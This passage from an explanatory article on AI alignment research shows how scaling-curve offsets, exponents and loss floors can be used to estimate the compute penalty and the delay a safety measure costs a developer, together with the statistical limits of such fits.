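# Reading the cost of AI safety measures from scaling curves: offsets, exponents and their limits

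## What a scaling curve is and how a safety cost appears in it

A scaling curve is a fitted relation between the amount of computation used to train an AI model and how well the model performs. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, can usually afford only one full-size training run, so they first train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size they plan to build.

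Some safety measures change how a model is trained and may make it less capable. For example, a developer may remove dangerous material from the training text, or design the model so that people can trace its outputs to recognisable concepts. Researchers can use scaling curves to estimate how much such a measure reduces capability. They train one series of models with the measure and one without, and fit a curve to each. The distance between the curves is an estimate of the reduction, and their shapes give some indication of whether it will grow as models get larger.

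### Loss and compute

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. The surprise of the token that actually follows is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. For example, the surprise is 0.69 nats if the model gave the token a probability of one half, and 2.30 nats if it gave one in ten. The loss is the average surprise over a large body of held-out text, which the model did not train on, so a lower loss means better predictions.

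Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in the training run. The usual approximation is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. A model of 100 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^18 FLOPs. Researchers count differently, and some leave out the parameters of the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 scaling-law papers in *(Mis)Fitting* and found 15 that do not describe how they counted parameters or FLOPs. When a safety measure adds parts to the model, it matters whether the count includes them.

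### The curve and its floor

The form that most of the argument about safety costs needs is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α).

E is the irreducible loss, or floor, which the fitted curve approaches as compute grows without limit. The rest of the loss, L − E, is the reducible loss. The factor A, the offset, sets how large the reducible loss is at a given budget, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports a fitted floor of 1.52 nats and a fitted factor of 1590. The exponent was fixed in advance at 1/6 on theoretical grounds. At that exponent, 64 times as much compute halves the reducible loss.

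| Compute (FLOPs) | Reducible loss | Loss | Slope of the raw loss on log-log axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.083 | 2.603 | −0.069 |
| 10^20 | 0.738 | 2.258 | −0.054 |
| 10^21 | 0.503 | 2.023 | −0.041 |
| 10^24 | 0.159 | 1.679 | −0.016 |

The fit rests on runs between roughly 2.5 × 10^18 and 4 × 10^21 FLOPs, so the bottom row is an extrapolation.

Researchers like to plot these curves on logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies by ten, because the equation then becomes a straight line with slope −α: log(L − E) = log A − α·log C. Raising A lifts the line without tilting it, while lowering α makes it less steep. If the floor E were zero, the raw loss would follow a pure power law and also plot as a straight line. With a floor above zero, the slope of the raw loss at any point is −α·(L − E)/L. This slope flattens towards zero as C grows, because the reducible part becomes a smaller share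 of the whole. The last column shows this flattening, although the exponent α is 1/6, about 0.167, in every row.

An exponent means little until one knows which loss it describes. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) compared two influential studies whose exponents look incompatible. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted raw loss and found an exponent of 0.057, while the later Chinchilla study allowed for a floor and found one between 0.155 and 0.178. Pearce and Song generated artificial data from the Chinchilla curve with the exponent of 0.178. They then followed Kaplan's group by restricting the data to smaller models and leaving out the embedding parameters, and fitted a power law with no floor, which gave an exponent of 0.069. The missing floor explains only part of this drop, but a reader who compared the two published exponents directly would have thought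 that one family of models improved about three times as fast as the other.

The meaning of the floor, E, is not fully settled. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the Chinchilla study, identified E with the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect model. Pearce and Song give the example of a passage's first token, where the best a model can do is predict from how common each token is overall. They add that limitations of the learning algorithm may also raise the floor, so a safety measure might raise it too. Nobody observes E directly, so it has to be estimated. The original Chinchilla analysis put it at 1.69 nats, and a later re-analysis, intended to correct errors in the fitting, put it at 1.82. This difference of 0.13 nats is larger than many of the gaps that a safety comparison has to detect.

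### Finding the curve with an IsoFLOP sweep

A budget of C FLOPs can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text, and most splits between model size and text waste compute. The curve L(C) is supposed to show the lowest loss achievable at each budget. The standard way to find this loss is an IsoFLOP sweep, a set of training runs that vary model size while holding compute fixed.

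1. Choose several compute budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues used nine, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs.
2. At each budget, train models of different sizes and give each the number of tokens that uses up the budget, D = C/(6N). At 6 × 10^18 FLOPs, a model of 100 million parameters gets 10 billion tokens and one of 400 million gets 2.5 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues also matched each run's learning-rate schedule to its length, because a schedule meant for a longer run leaves the loss higher than it need be.
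3. Plot final loss against the logarithm of model size. The points should form a valley, with models that are too small on one side and models that saw too little text on the other.
4. Fit a parabola to the valley. Its lowest point gives the best model size for that budget and the best loss.
5. Fit a curve through the best losses from all the budgets.

Papers differ on the last step. *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models* (2023) and *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) fit a straight line to the logarithm of the raw loss, with no floor, while *Neural Scaling Universality* includes a floor.

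Another method fits every run at once. Hoffmann and colleagues modelled loss as a floor plus two terms, one shrinking with parameters as N^(−p) and the other with tokens as D^(−q). Minimising that sum at fixed compute again gives E + A·C^(−α), with α = pq/(p + q). The re-analysed Chinchilla values, p = 0.348 and q = 0.366, give the 0.178 quoted above. Agreement between two such methods provides only limited reassurance. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) applies an IsoFLOP fit and a second estimator to the same runs, and describes their agreement as a sensitivity check, not independent validation.

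For a safety comparison, each series needs its own sweep of model sizes, since a change to training can change which size is best for a given amount of compute. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language*, a paper from outside safety, compares ordinary language models, which write one token after another, with diffusion models, which start from noise and refine it into text. At equal compute, the best size for one version of its diffusion model had 3.4 times fewer parameters than the best ordinary model. Training both at the ordinary model's best size would have made the diffusion method look worse than it is. In the same way, a safety measure could look more harmful than it is if tested at a size that doesn't suit it, or less harmful if the chosen size suits it better than the baseline.

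### The safety cost, or alignment tax

The safety cost of a measure is the capability, compute or money that a developer gives up by applying it, compared with the same system without it. Researchers commonly call this the "alignment tax", where alignment means making an AI system try to do what people want. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who described it as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) had proposed that a careful project would take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever is less, than a project that cut every corner, even if both had the same ideas and similar computing resources.

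The word "tax" is slightly misleading because it can refer to developers' time, extra compute or lower performance as well as money, according to the entry for the term on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place. The entry also describes the two extremes. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. At the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all of its usefulness, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none.

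Christiano distinguished two responses to the tax. Companies or governments can pay it, perhaps under an agreement that also binds their competitors, or researchers can reduce it, either by advancing kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by finding ways to align existing ones. An estimate from scaling curves helps with both. Whether a company will pay depends on how large the tax is at the scale where the company competes, and a researcher trying to reduce the tax needs to know which part of it grows with scale.

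A plot of loss against compute leaves out some costs of a safety measure, such as staff time and months of delay. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike separates lost performance from the expense of developing the measure and from the delay before release. Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on, and that most of this expense did not depend on the model's size.

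### Two ways to read the gap

Suppose a safety measure raises A by 5% in the numerical example and leaves E and α unchanged. At 10^20 FLOPs, the constrained model has a loss of 2.295, compared with 2.258 for the unconstrained model.

Read vertically, the cost is the performance lost at equal compute, here 0.037 nats. This is the easier number to obtain, because it needs only two models trained with the same compute, but it is hard to interpret. Few people have a sense of how much 0.037 nats matters, and the answer depends on the position on the curve, since a given improvement in loss takes more compute where the curve is flatter.

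The horizontal gap between the curves gives the cost as the extra compute needed for equal performance. The constrained model reaches a loss of 2.258 at about 1.34 × 10^20 FLOPs, so its developer needs 34% more compute. The ratio of the two budgets, 1.34, is the compute penalty. Unlike a gap in nats, it can be converted into chips, electricity and money. But it depends on the fitted curve, because the budget at which the constrained model would catch up has to be estimated, often without a run at that budget.

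Leike draws much the same distinction for finished models. A performance tax is a drop from score Z to a lower score Z′ on some capability. Leike considers it more natural to express this drop as the percentage of extra compute needed to restore score Z, counting the compute the model uses to answer, not the compute used to train it. If the aligned model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. Leike thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch suppliers.

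### What people mean by a fixed offset

Claims that a safety measure has a small, fixed cost often rest on the word "offset", which has several meanings. Guide Labs, an interpretability company that builds models whose predictions pass through human-readable concepts, has used the word, or something close to it, in three ways for one line of work. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a small vertical shift between parallel lines on log-log axes. Parallel lines there mean a constant ratio, which is what a change in the factor A produces, although the fit was to raw loss. Guide Labs' web summary, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), describes the fixed offset as "a small constant gap" between curves of the same slope, which taken literally is a constant number of nats. The full technical report of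 the same title (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to a small, fixed shift in the scaling exponents themselves. Pearce and Song call the floor E the offset.

These three changes affect large models differently. In the numerical example, a 5% rise in A adds 0.037 nats to the loss at 10^20 FLOPs but only 0.008 at 10^24, because it always adds 5% of the reducible loss, which shrinks as compute grows. A constant gap of 0.037 nats is still 0.037 at 10^24. It raises the floor of the loss, so a model with the gap can never match the lowest losses of a model without it, however much compute is used. Even a slightly lower exponent makes the ratio between the two models' reducible losses grow with compute, so a fixed shift in the exponent does not have a fixed effect on loss. It is safest to use "offset" only for a change in the factor A and to call the other two a constant gap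 in nats and a change in exponent.

At a single budget, a change in A, E or α can produce the same gap. A developer who has measured a small gap on small models and plans to scale up therefore needs to know which of the three the safety measure changed, and whether the small runs contain enough information to tell.

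## What each kind of shift implies for a developer who keeps scaling

The compute penalty puts all three changes on one scale. Write L(C) = E + A·C^(−α) for the unconstrained model and L′(C) = E′ + A′·C^(−α′) for the model with the safety measure. If the unconstrained developer spends C on training, the penalty k is the factor that solves

L′(kC) = L(C).

Whether k stays put or grows with C depends on which of the three numbers the measure altered.

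### A worse offset

Suppose only A changes. The floors cancel, and the equation becomes A′·(kC)^(−α) = A·C^(−α). The factor C^(−α) stands on both sides and drops out, which leaves

k = (A′/A)^(1/α).

C no longer appears, so the penalty is the same for a small experiment and for a frontier model. With α = 0.15, offsetting a 5% increase in reducible loss takes 1.38 times the compute, and offsetting a 10% increase takes 1.89 times. An increase of only 41% makes the penalty tenfold.

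Because of the power 1/α, offsetting a small percentage increase in reducible loss can take a large increase in compute, and the flatter the curve, the larger that increase. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) makes the same point about a single curve, where the compute needed for a target loss grows as the reducible loss raised to the power −1/α. Lu's illustrations use an exponent of 0.063, at which offsetting the same 5% takes 2.17 times the compute instead of 1.38. A report that a measure "adds 5% to reducible loss" is therefore hard to interpret without the exponent.

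Researchers who study algorithmic progress use the same arithmetic in the other direction. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a better algorithm as one that shifts the scaling curve left by a factor called the compute efficiency gain. Effective compute is that gain times the compute used. A safety measure with a pure offset is an efficiency loss. At k = 1.38, the developer gets the results that 72% of the compute would have produced without the measure.

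### A worse exponent

If the exponent changes as well, the powers of C no longer cancel. Solving A′·(kC)^(−α′) = A·C^(−α) for k gives

k = (A′/A)^(1/α′) · C^(α/α′ − 1).

When α′ is lower than α, the power of C is positive and the penalty grows without bound, though it may grow slowly. If α falls from 0.15 to 0.14, the power is 1/14, so each tenfold increase in compute raises the penalty by 18%, and a millionfold increase multiplies it by about 2.7. If α falls to 0.10 instead, the power is 1/2, and the same millionfold increase multiplies the penalty by 1,000.

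When the exponents differ, A and A′ multiply different powers of C, so the ratio A′/A depends on the units of compute. With C in FLOPs, a ratio of 1.05 means that the curves would be 5% apart at a budget of one FLOP, which is far below any real training budget. It is more useful to let r be the ratio of the two reducible losses at a reference budget C₀ inside the range of the experiments. The formula is then k = r^(1/α′) · (C/C₀)^(α/α′ − 1).

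A penalty of this kind changes with scale, so anyone who quotes one has to give the scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the same ambiguity in algorithms with invented numbers. A company trains a model on 10^25 FLOPs in 2025 and another on 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOPs to match the 2026 model, the new algorithms look about 3 times as efficient. But if the company runs the 2026 algorithms on the 2025 budget, and the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOPs to match the result, the new ones look only 2.5 times as efficient. Similarly, if a safety measure lowers the exponent, measuring its penalty at the scale of last year's run will understate the penalty on next year's.

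### A higher floor

Now let the measure add a constant gap of δ nats and change nothing else. Let R stand for the unconstrained model's reducible loss at budget C. The constrained developer has to make up δ out of its own reducible loss, so R = δ + R·k^(−α), and

k = (1 − δ/R)^(−1/α).

As compute grows, R shrinks towards δ and the penalty grows without bound. Once R falls below δ, the equation has no solution, so the constrained developer cannot match the other at any budget.

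The table uses the earlier numerical example, with a gap of about 0.037 nats at 10^20 FLOPs for each measure. In the exponent column, the two curves meet at 10^18 FLOPs and the exponent falls from 0.167 to 0.156.

| Unconstrained compute (FLOPs) | Penalty, worse offset | Penalty, worse exponent | Penalty, higher floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.36 |
| 10^22 | 1.34 | 1.87 | 1.99 |
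| 10^24 | 1.34 | 2.55 | 4.9 |
| 10^26 | 1.34 | 3.49 | 65 |
| 10^28 | 1.34 | 4.77 | No budget is enough |

In the last column, the constrained model can no longer match the unconstrained one beyond about 6 × 10^27 FLOPs. The lower rows extrapolate far beyond the runs used in the example, so they illustrate the formulas rather than forecast results. Still, they are not absurdly far from current training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

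A higher floor can reflect a loss of capability that developers wanted. If they remove a dangerous subject from the training text, the model will predict text on that subject badly. Suppose such text makes up 1% of the held-out data and the model's loss on it stays 2 nats higher at every scale. The average loss then stays 0.02 nats higher, even if the model predicts all other text as well as before. In this case, the penalty formula is informative only if researchers measure loss on the subjects in which the model should stay capable.

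### Parallel lines in raw loss

People often argue for a constant penalty by plotting log loss against log compute for both series and observing that the lines are parallel. This works if the plot shows reducible loss, but it fails if the plot shows raw loss and the loss floor is above zero.

Parallel lines on a log plot mean a constant ratio, say L′ = (1 + ε)·L. Substituting the curve for L gives

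L′ = (1 + ε)·E + (1 + ε)·A·C^(−α).

A constant percentage gap in raw loss leaves the exponent unchanged but raises both the factor A and the floor by the same fraction, ε. In the example with E = 1.52, a 1% gap implies a floor 0.015 nats higher. The compute penalty rises from 1.20 at 10^20 FLOPs to 1.9 at 10^24 and 4.2 at 10^26. Someone who treated the raw-loss line as a pure power law would read its slope near 10^20 FLOPs as 0.054, calculate a penalty of 1.01^(1/0.054) = 1.20, and wrongly expect it to stay the same at every scale.

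If only the offset changes, the raw-loss lines converge. A 5% increase in reducible loss raises raw loss by 2.1% at 10^19 FLOPs and by 1.2% at 10^21. The gap narrows by less than one percentage point over a hundredfold increase in compute, so the lines would look parallel on a published plot. Guide Labs fitted its parallel lines for interpretable models to raw loss, so they are compatible with either a constant penalty or a growing one. They would show that the penalty is constant only if the loss floor were zero.

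### A worse offset with a better exponent

A measure might make small models worse and still improve the rate at which they get better. The constrained curve then starts above the other and eventually crosses it. Setting A′·C^(−α′) equal to A·C^(−α) gives the crossover,

C = (A′/A)^(1/(α′ − α)).

In this example, the unit of compute is the budget at which the constrained model is 5% worse, so A′/A = 1.05. If the constrained model's exponent is better by 0.002, the curves cross at about 4 × 10^10 units. If it is better by 0.004, they cross at about 2 × 10^5. With a unit of 10^18 FLOPs, roughly the size of a small experiment, the first crossover is at 4 × 10^28 FLOPs, several hundred times the 10^26 that Kaplan mentions. The second is at 2 × 10^23 FLOPs, which frontier developers passed long ago.

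So a difference of 0.002 in the exponent, well within the error of many fits, moves the crossover by a factor of 200,000, which makes the crossover a poor basis for planning. The penalty at the scale the developer intends to use varies much less. With α = 0.15, the penalty at 10^26 FLOPs is 1.08 in the first case and 0.85 in the second. The developer would still like to know whether the measure needs 8% more compute or 15% less, but could manage either way.

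Some writers call a penalty below 1 a negative alignment tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, argues that researchers should look for techniques that make a system both safer and more capable, since competitors would adopt them without any agreement. Commenters raised two objections that matter for reading a crossover. One was that safety work could improve AI on average while the easiest safe version of a transformative system remained harder to build than the easiest dangerous one. The other was that a safety technique still costs a laboratory something if it knows a cheaper way to raise capability. Likewise, when rivals can copy the part of a technique that improves the exponent and leave out the part that provides safety, the penalty should be measured against their improved curve, and it may be back above 1.

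The opposite combination, a better offset with a worse exponent, follows the same formula but is more dangerous for a planner, because the measure seems to leave performance unchanged or even improve it in every small experiment, then reduces performance at scales beyond the crossover.

### From compute to delay

Few developers can simply buy k times as many chips. More often they wait until they can afford the larger run. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, it takes t years to grow by a factor of g^t, and setting g^t = k gives the delay in years:

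delay = ln k / ln g.

The formula assumes that growth is steady and exponential, and that the constrained developer has the same growth as everyone else. The second assumption would fail if, for example, the safety measure ruled out a new architecture that rivals adopted.

The value of g is uncertain because it is the product of two estimated trends. The first is the growth of training compute for frontier language models, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts at 5 times a year since 2020. Kaplan cautions that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. The second is software progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. An often-cited 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues is about 3 times a year, while Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* puts it at about 6. Epoch's essay on software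 progress gives a guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and says that the guess might change from day to day.

| Growth g per year | Assumption | Delay at k = 1.38 | Delay at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Training compute grows only as fast as quarterly chip sales; no software progress | 4.3 months | 30 months |
| 5 | Training compute keeps to its trend; no software progress | 2.4 months | 17 months |
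| 15 | The same, with software progress of 3 times a year | 1.4 months | 10 months |
| 30 | The same, with 6 times | 1.1 months | 8 months |
| 50 | The same, with 10 times | 1.0 month | 7 months |

The delay depends on the logarithm of the growth rate, so it varies less than the growth rate does. With training compute on trend, the delay from a tenfold penalty falls from 12 months at the slow end of that 80% interval for software to 5 months at the fast end. Multiplying the two trends may count some progress twice, though, because the Epoch essay also argues that part of what looks like software progress comes from algorithms that help more as training runs grow.

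A developer with a fixed budget can also wait for software improvements alone to offset the penalty, and the wait may be shorter if others have already reached the capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year between 2023 and 2025. At those rates, a tenfold compute penalty would take 7 to 10 months to offset. That is the time needed to catch up with a known result, and it is only weak evidence of how fast the same developer could push the frontier.

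When growth slows, every penalty causes a longer delay, and halving ln g doubles the delay from any given k. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI systems can complete. In the model, investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, so the horizon's growth is proportional to the growth of compute. If that is right, a slowdown in chips would also slow progress in software.

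A constant penalty means a constant lag only while compute keeps getting exponentially cheaper or more plentiful. Lu considers a case in which efficiency never improves and a developer adds the same amount of compute each year. Total compute then grows as 1 + t, and a developer with penalty k arrives (k − 1)(1 + t) years late. At k = 1.38, that lag is about 5 months at the start and nearly 2 years after four years.

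A developer that knows how fast its loss is falling can also convert a gap in loss directly into time, without first converting it into compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's base models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety limits (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note from the evaluation group METR, found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A safety measure that added 0.01 to this loss would have set OpenAI back five and a half months at the earlier pace and a little over three weeks at the later one.

 

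Neither figure deserves much weight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI had little held-out text to measure on, that a change of tokenizer between models may have distorted the series, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. The series also leaves out everything after pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost alike on it, although the later model was far more capable, so the slow pace before 2026 exaggerates the delay a small gap in loss would have caused. The fast pace may not last. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that it most likely reflects a one-off catch-up, in which OpenAI applied two years of accumulated research after a long failure to scale up pretraining.

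For a worse exponent, the delay behaves differently. Let the two curves meet at C₀, and let the unconstrained developer's effective compute grow from there for t years, to C₀·g^t. The penalty is then g^(t·(α/α′ − 1)), and its delay is

delay = (α/α′ − 1)·t.

If α falls from 0.15 to 0.14, the constrained developer reaches a given loss later than its rival by one fourteenth of the time elapsed, which is about 2.6 months after three years and 8.6 months after ten. Its progress in log reducible loss is permanently 93% as fast as its rival's, and the delay does not depend on how fast compute grows. Elapsed time is counted from the scale where the two curves met, usually that of the small experiments, so some of the delay has already built up by the time the developer trains a frontier model.

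### Safety tax functions

The discussion so far covers the cost of one fixed measure, but a measure that makes a small model safe may not be enough for a large one. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes this changing requirement with a curve that plots the level of safety needed to avert the risk against the capability level of a dangerous technology. The curve's shape depends on the problem.

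Some problems can be solved once, such as noisy signals, which error-correcting codes fix permanently with trivial overhead. The curve flattens once somebody has found the solution. Problems at the other extreme, such as computer security, are ongoing. Each advance in the underlying technology opens new lines of attack, so the curve keeps climbing. Most real cases are mixed. Error-correcting codes still permanently reduce efficiency a little, and particular security holes often have clean fixes.

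Cotton-Barratt then measures both axes by investment, in dollars or researcher-months, so that the ratio of safety investment to capability investment is a tax rate. On log-log axes, each constant tax rate is a 45-degree line, and a higher rate is a parallel line further up. Finally, Cotton-Barratt plots the tax rate against capability, and expects a typical curve to start low while the technology is too weak to do much harm, rise to a peak while people are still working out how to make it safe, and settle at a lower long-run level.

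If one counts only training compute and expresses the tax as k − 1, a worse offset keeps the tax constant as the developer scales, at 38% in the running example. A worse exponent makes the tax rise without limit, and a higher floor makes it approach infinity at a finite level of capability. A worse offset combined with a better exponent makes the tax fall and eventually turn negative.

But Cotton-Barratt's curve shows the investment that safety requires, including research, whereas a pair of scaling curves shows the tax from one particular measure, whether or not that measure is sufficient. A developer that moved to stronger measures as its models grew could face a rising tax even if each measure had a pure offset. This is one reason to study burden exponents, which describe how the effort needed for a fixed level of safety grows with model size.

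There is also no single required level. Cotton-Barratt draws a contour for each degree of risk that people might tolerate. Where people understand a problem well, the contours lie close together, and a little more spending adds much more safety. For AI the contours may be far apart, so a developer with a 38% tax could be on a very safe contour or a very risky one without knowing which.

### Which shift matters for competition

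A constant penalty is arguably harmless. It doesn't grow with scale, and at recent rates of growth a penalty of 1.38 is a delay of weeks. A developer can also plan for it, because small experiments already show its full size. A worse exponent or a higher floor has none of these advantages, and will eventually hurt any developer who keeps scaling.

A constant penalty can still be large: a factor of ten means a delay of 7 to 30 months in the table of delays. Later software progress does not cancel the delay, because rivals get the same progress. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a developer with a lead of T years can accept a penalty of up to g^T and still arrive first. For a three-month lead, that limit is about 1.5 if effective compute grows 5-fold a year and 2.3 if it grows 30-fold. A penalty of 1.38 is within both limits, but a penalty of 10 exceeds them.

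*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of work with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, formally models this tension as a race. Each competitor divides its spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how it fares against the others. Because position relative to rivals is what counts, a large fixed handicap can lose a developer the race at the start, long before any difference in exponents shows. If every competitor bears the same penalty, under an agreement or a law, their order need not change, but they all reach any given level of performance later.

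A small loss in the exponent can be tolerable for years. If the exponent falls from 0.15 to 0.14, as in the earlier example, and the curves meet at today's scale, a constrained developer with twice its rival's compute stays ahead until compute has grown 2^14-fold, or about 16,000-fold. That takes six years at 5-fold annual growth and just under three at 30-fold. The compute penalty reaches tenfold only after compute has grown by a factor of 10^14. Over any period that a company plans for, the tenfold offset is much worse than this loss in the exponent.

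The ranking reverses when the exponent falls sharply. A fall from 0.15 to 0.10 produces a tenfold penalty after only a hundredfold increase in compute, which takes less than three years even at 5-fold growth a year.

Cotton-Barratt's tentative ranking of what makes a safety tax hard to meet supports the same conclusion. It puts the height of the peak first, then how suddenly the peak arrives and how long it lasts, and finally the long-run level. A requirement that never exceeds 0.1% of the investment in capabilities should be fairly easy to meet, while one that reaches 1,000 times that investment would need very serious coordination. Cotton-Barratt guesses that for AI the peak will come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. On that view, the penalty over the range of compute where the danger is greatest matters more than any other feature of a scaling curve, and a developer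 with a lower exponent but a small penalty in that range would be better placed than one with a perfect exponent and a tenfold offset.

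## How well a few model sizes can fix an offset and an exponent

The penalty formulas treat the offset and the exponent as known, but researchers estimate both from a few training runs. The errors in those estimates can easily be larger than the effect of the safety measure.

### The error on a slope

Suppose a researcher trains models at m compute budgets, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale over R decades (factors of ten), and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the loss. The slope of the line is minus the exponent. Let σ be the standard deviation of the points around the line. The 95% confidence interval for the slope then extends on each side by a half-width of

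t(m−2)·σ/√Sxx, where Sxx = (R ln 10)²·m(m+1)/[12(m−1)].

Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the compute budgets from their average, in natural-log units. The multiplier t(m−2) comes from Student's t distribution and accounts for estimating σ from the same few points. It is 12.7 for three points, 4.3 for four and 2.4 for eight. The formula assumes that the true relationship is a straight line and that the points scatter around it independently and equally widely.

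*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) uses this formula to plan measurements of burden exponents. With five model sizes spanning two orders of magnitude, the half-width is 0.87σ, so estimating a burden exponent to within 0.1 requires measuring the burden at each size to within about 11%. Loss exponents are much smaller, so they need much finer measurement.

Suppose there are two series of models, one with a safety measure and one without. Each has four compute budgets, the number in Guide Labs' published sweep of interpretable models, running from 10^19 to 1.6 × 10^20 FLOPs, or 1.2 decades. These budgets give Sxx = 4.24. If the losses scatter by 0.5% (σ = 0.005), each slope has a standard error of 0.0024. The squared errors of independent slopes add, so the difference between the two slopes has a standard error of 0.0034. Each series has two more points than its line has parameters,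 which leaves four degrees of freedom in total. The multiplier is therefore t(4) = 2.78, and the half-width on the difference in exponents is 0.0095.

Suppose the true exponents, fitted to raw loss with no floor, are 0.050 without the measure and 0.045 with it. The difference of 0.005 is about half the half-width, and an experiment of this design would detect it only about one time in five. Yet the penalty grows as C^(0.050/0.045 − 1), so it increases 4.6-fold when compute C increases a millionfold.

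| Budgets per series | Range in decades | Scatter in loss | Half-width on the exponent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.5% | 0.0095 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.5% | 0.0060 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.5% | 0.0038 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.5% | 0.0024 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.1% | 0.0019 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 3.5% | 0.067 |

Widening the range helps more than adding budgets inside it, because the half-width is inversely proportional to R. But widening it from 1.2 decades to three, with the same smallest run, makes the largest run 63 times bigger.

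### How much losses scatter

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) made the largest survey of this noise in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*. They collected losses from 485 published models in more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. For each family they set aside the largest models, fitted a curve to the others and compared its prediction with the actual loss. The best typical error was 4%. They took this to be near the limit of what anyone can measure, since earlier work had found differences of up to 3.5% between models trained identically except for the random seed, which sets a model's initial weights and often the order of its training data. At 3.5% scatter, the half-width is larger than the exponent (last row of the table).

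Careful experiments can leave much smaller residuals. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 models with one consistent recipe and fitted a more flexible curve than the Chinchilla form. The residuals shrank from about 0.002 bits per character for small models to 0.0004 for large ones, which is under 1% of the loss at every size and under 0.2% at the largest. So 0.5% is a reasonable assumption for a controlled sweep, but a poor one for a comparison of models trained by different groups.

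Part of the scatter comes from measuring loss on a finite sample of text rather than from training. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) separates this sampling error from the effect of the seed. It estimates the sampling error from the spread of losses across validation sequences within one run, then subtracts it from the variance between runs with different seeds. The distinction is useful in a safety comparison because using the same validation text for both series cancels much of the sampling error but not the seed effect.

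For forecasting, Choshen and colleagues call five models "a safe bet" and recommend adding models of new sizes over repeating old sizes with new seeds, since a model of a new size also has a new seed. They also found that one odd model can spoil a fit, as the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model did, and that cross-validation on the smaller models didn't reveal the problem. For a safety comparison, a few repeated seeds can be useful, at least at one size, because they give an estimate of σ that doesn't depend on the curve being right.

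They also recommend fitting the losses at a run's intermediate checkpoints as well as its final loss. This greatly improved their predictions, provided they dropped the noisy start of training. For some families, including OPT and Pythia, the error exceeded 15% with all the data and fell to between 4% and 10% without the first 10 billion tokens. Choshen says in MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* that "you don't pay anything in the training" for the extra data. But checkpoints from one run share a seed, a data order and any mistake in the settings, so fifty checkpoints from each of four runs are closer to four independent observations than to 200. Putting m = 200 into the formula would make the interval far too narrow. Li and colleagues also fitted checkpoints from two sets of runs in their survey *(Mis)Fitting*, and found that this sometimes stabilised the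 fit, but not reliably.

### An offset at one unit of compute

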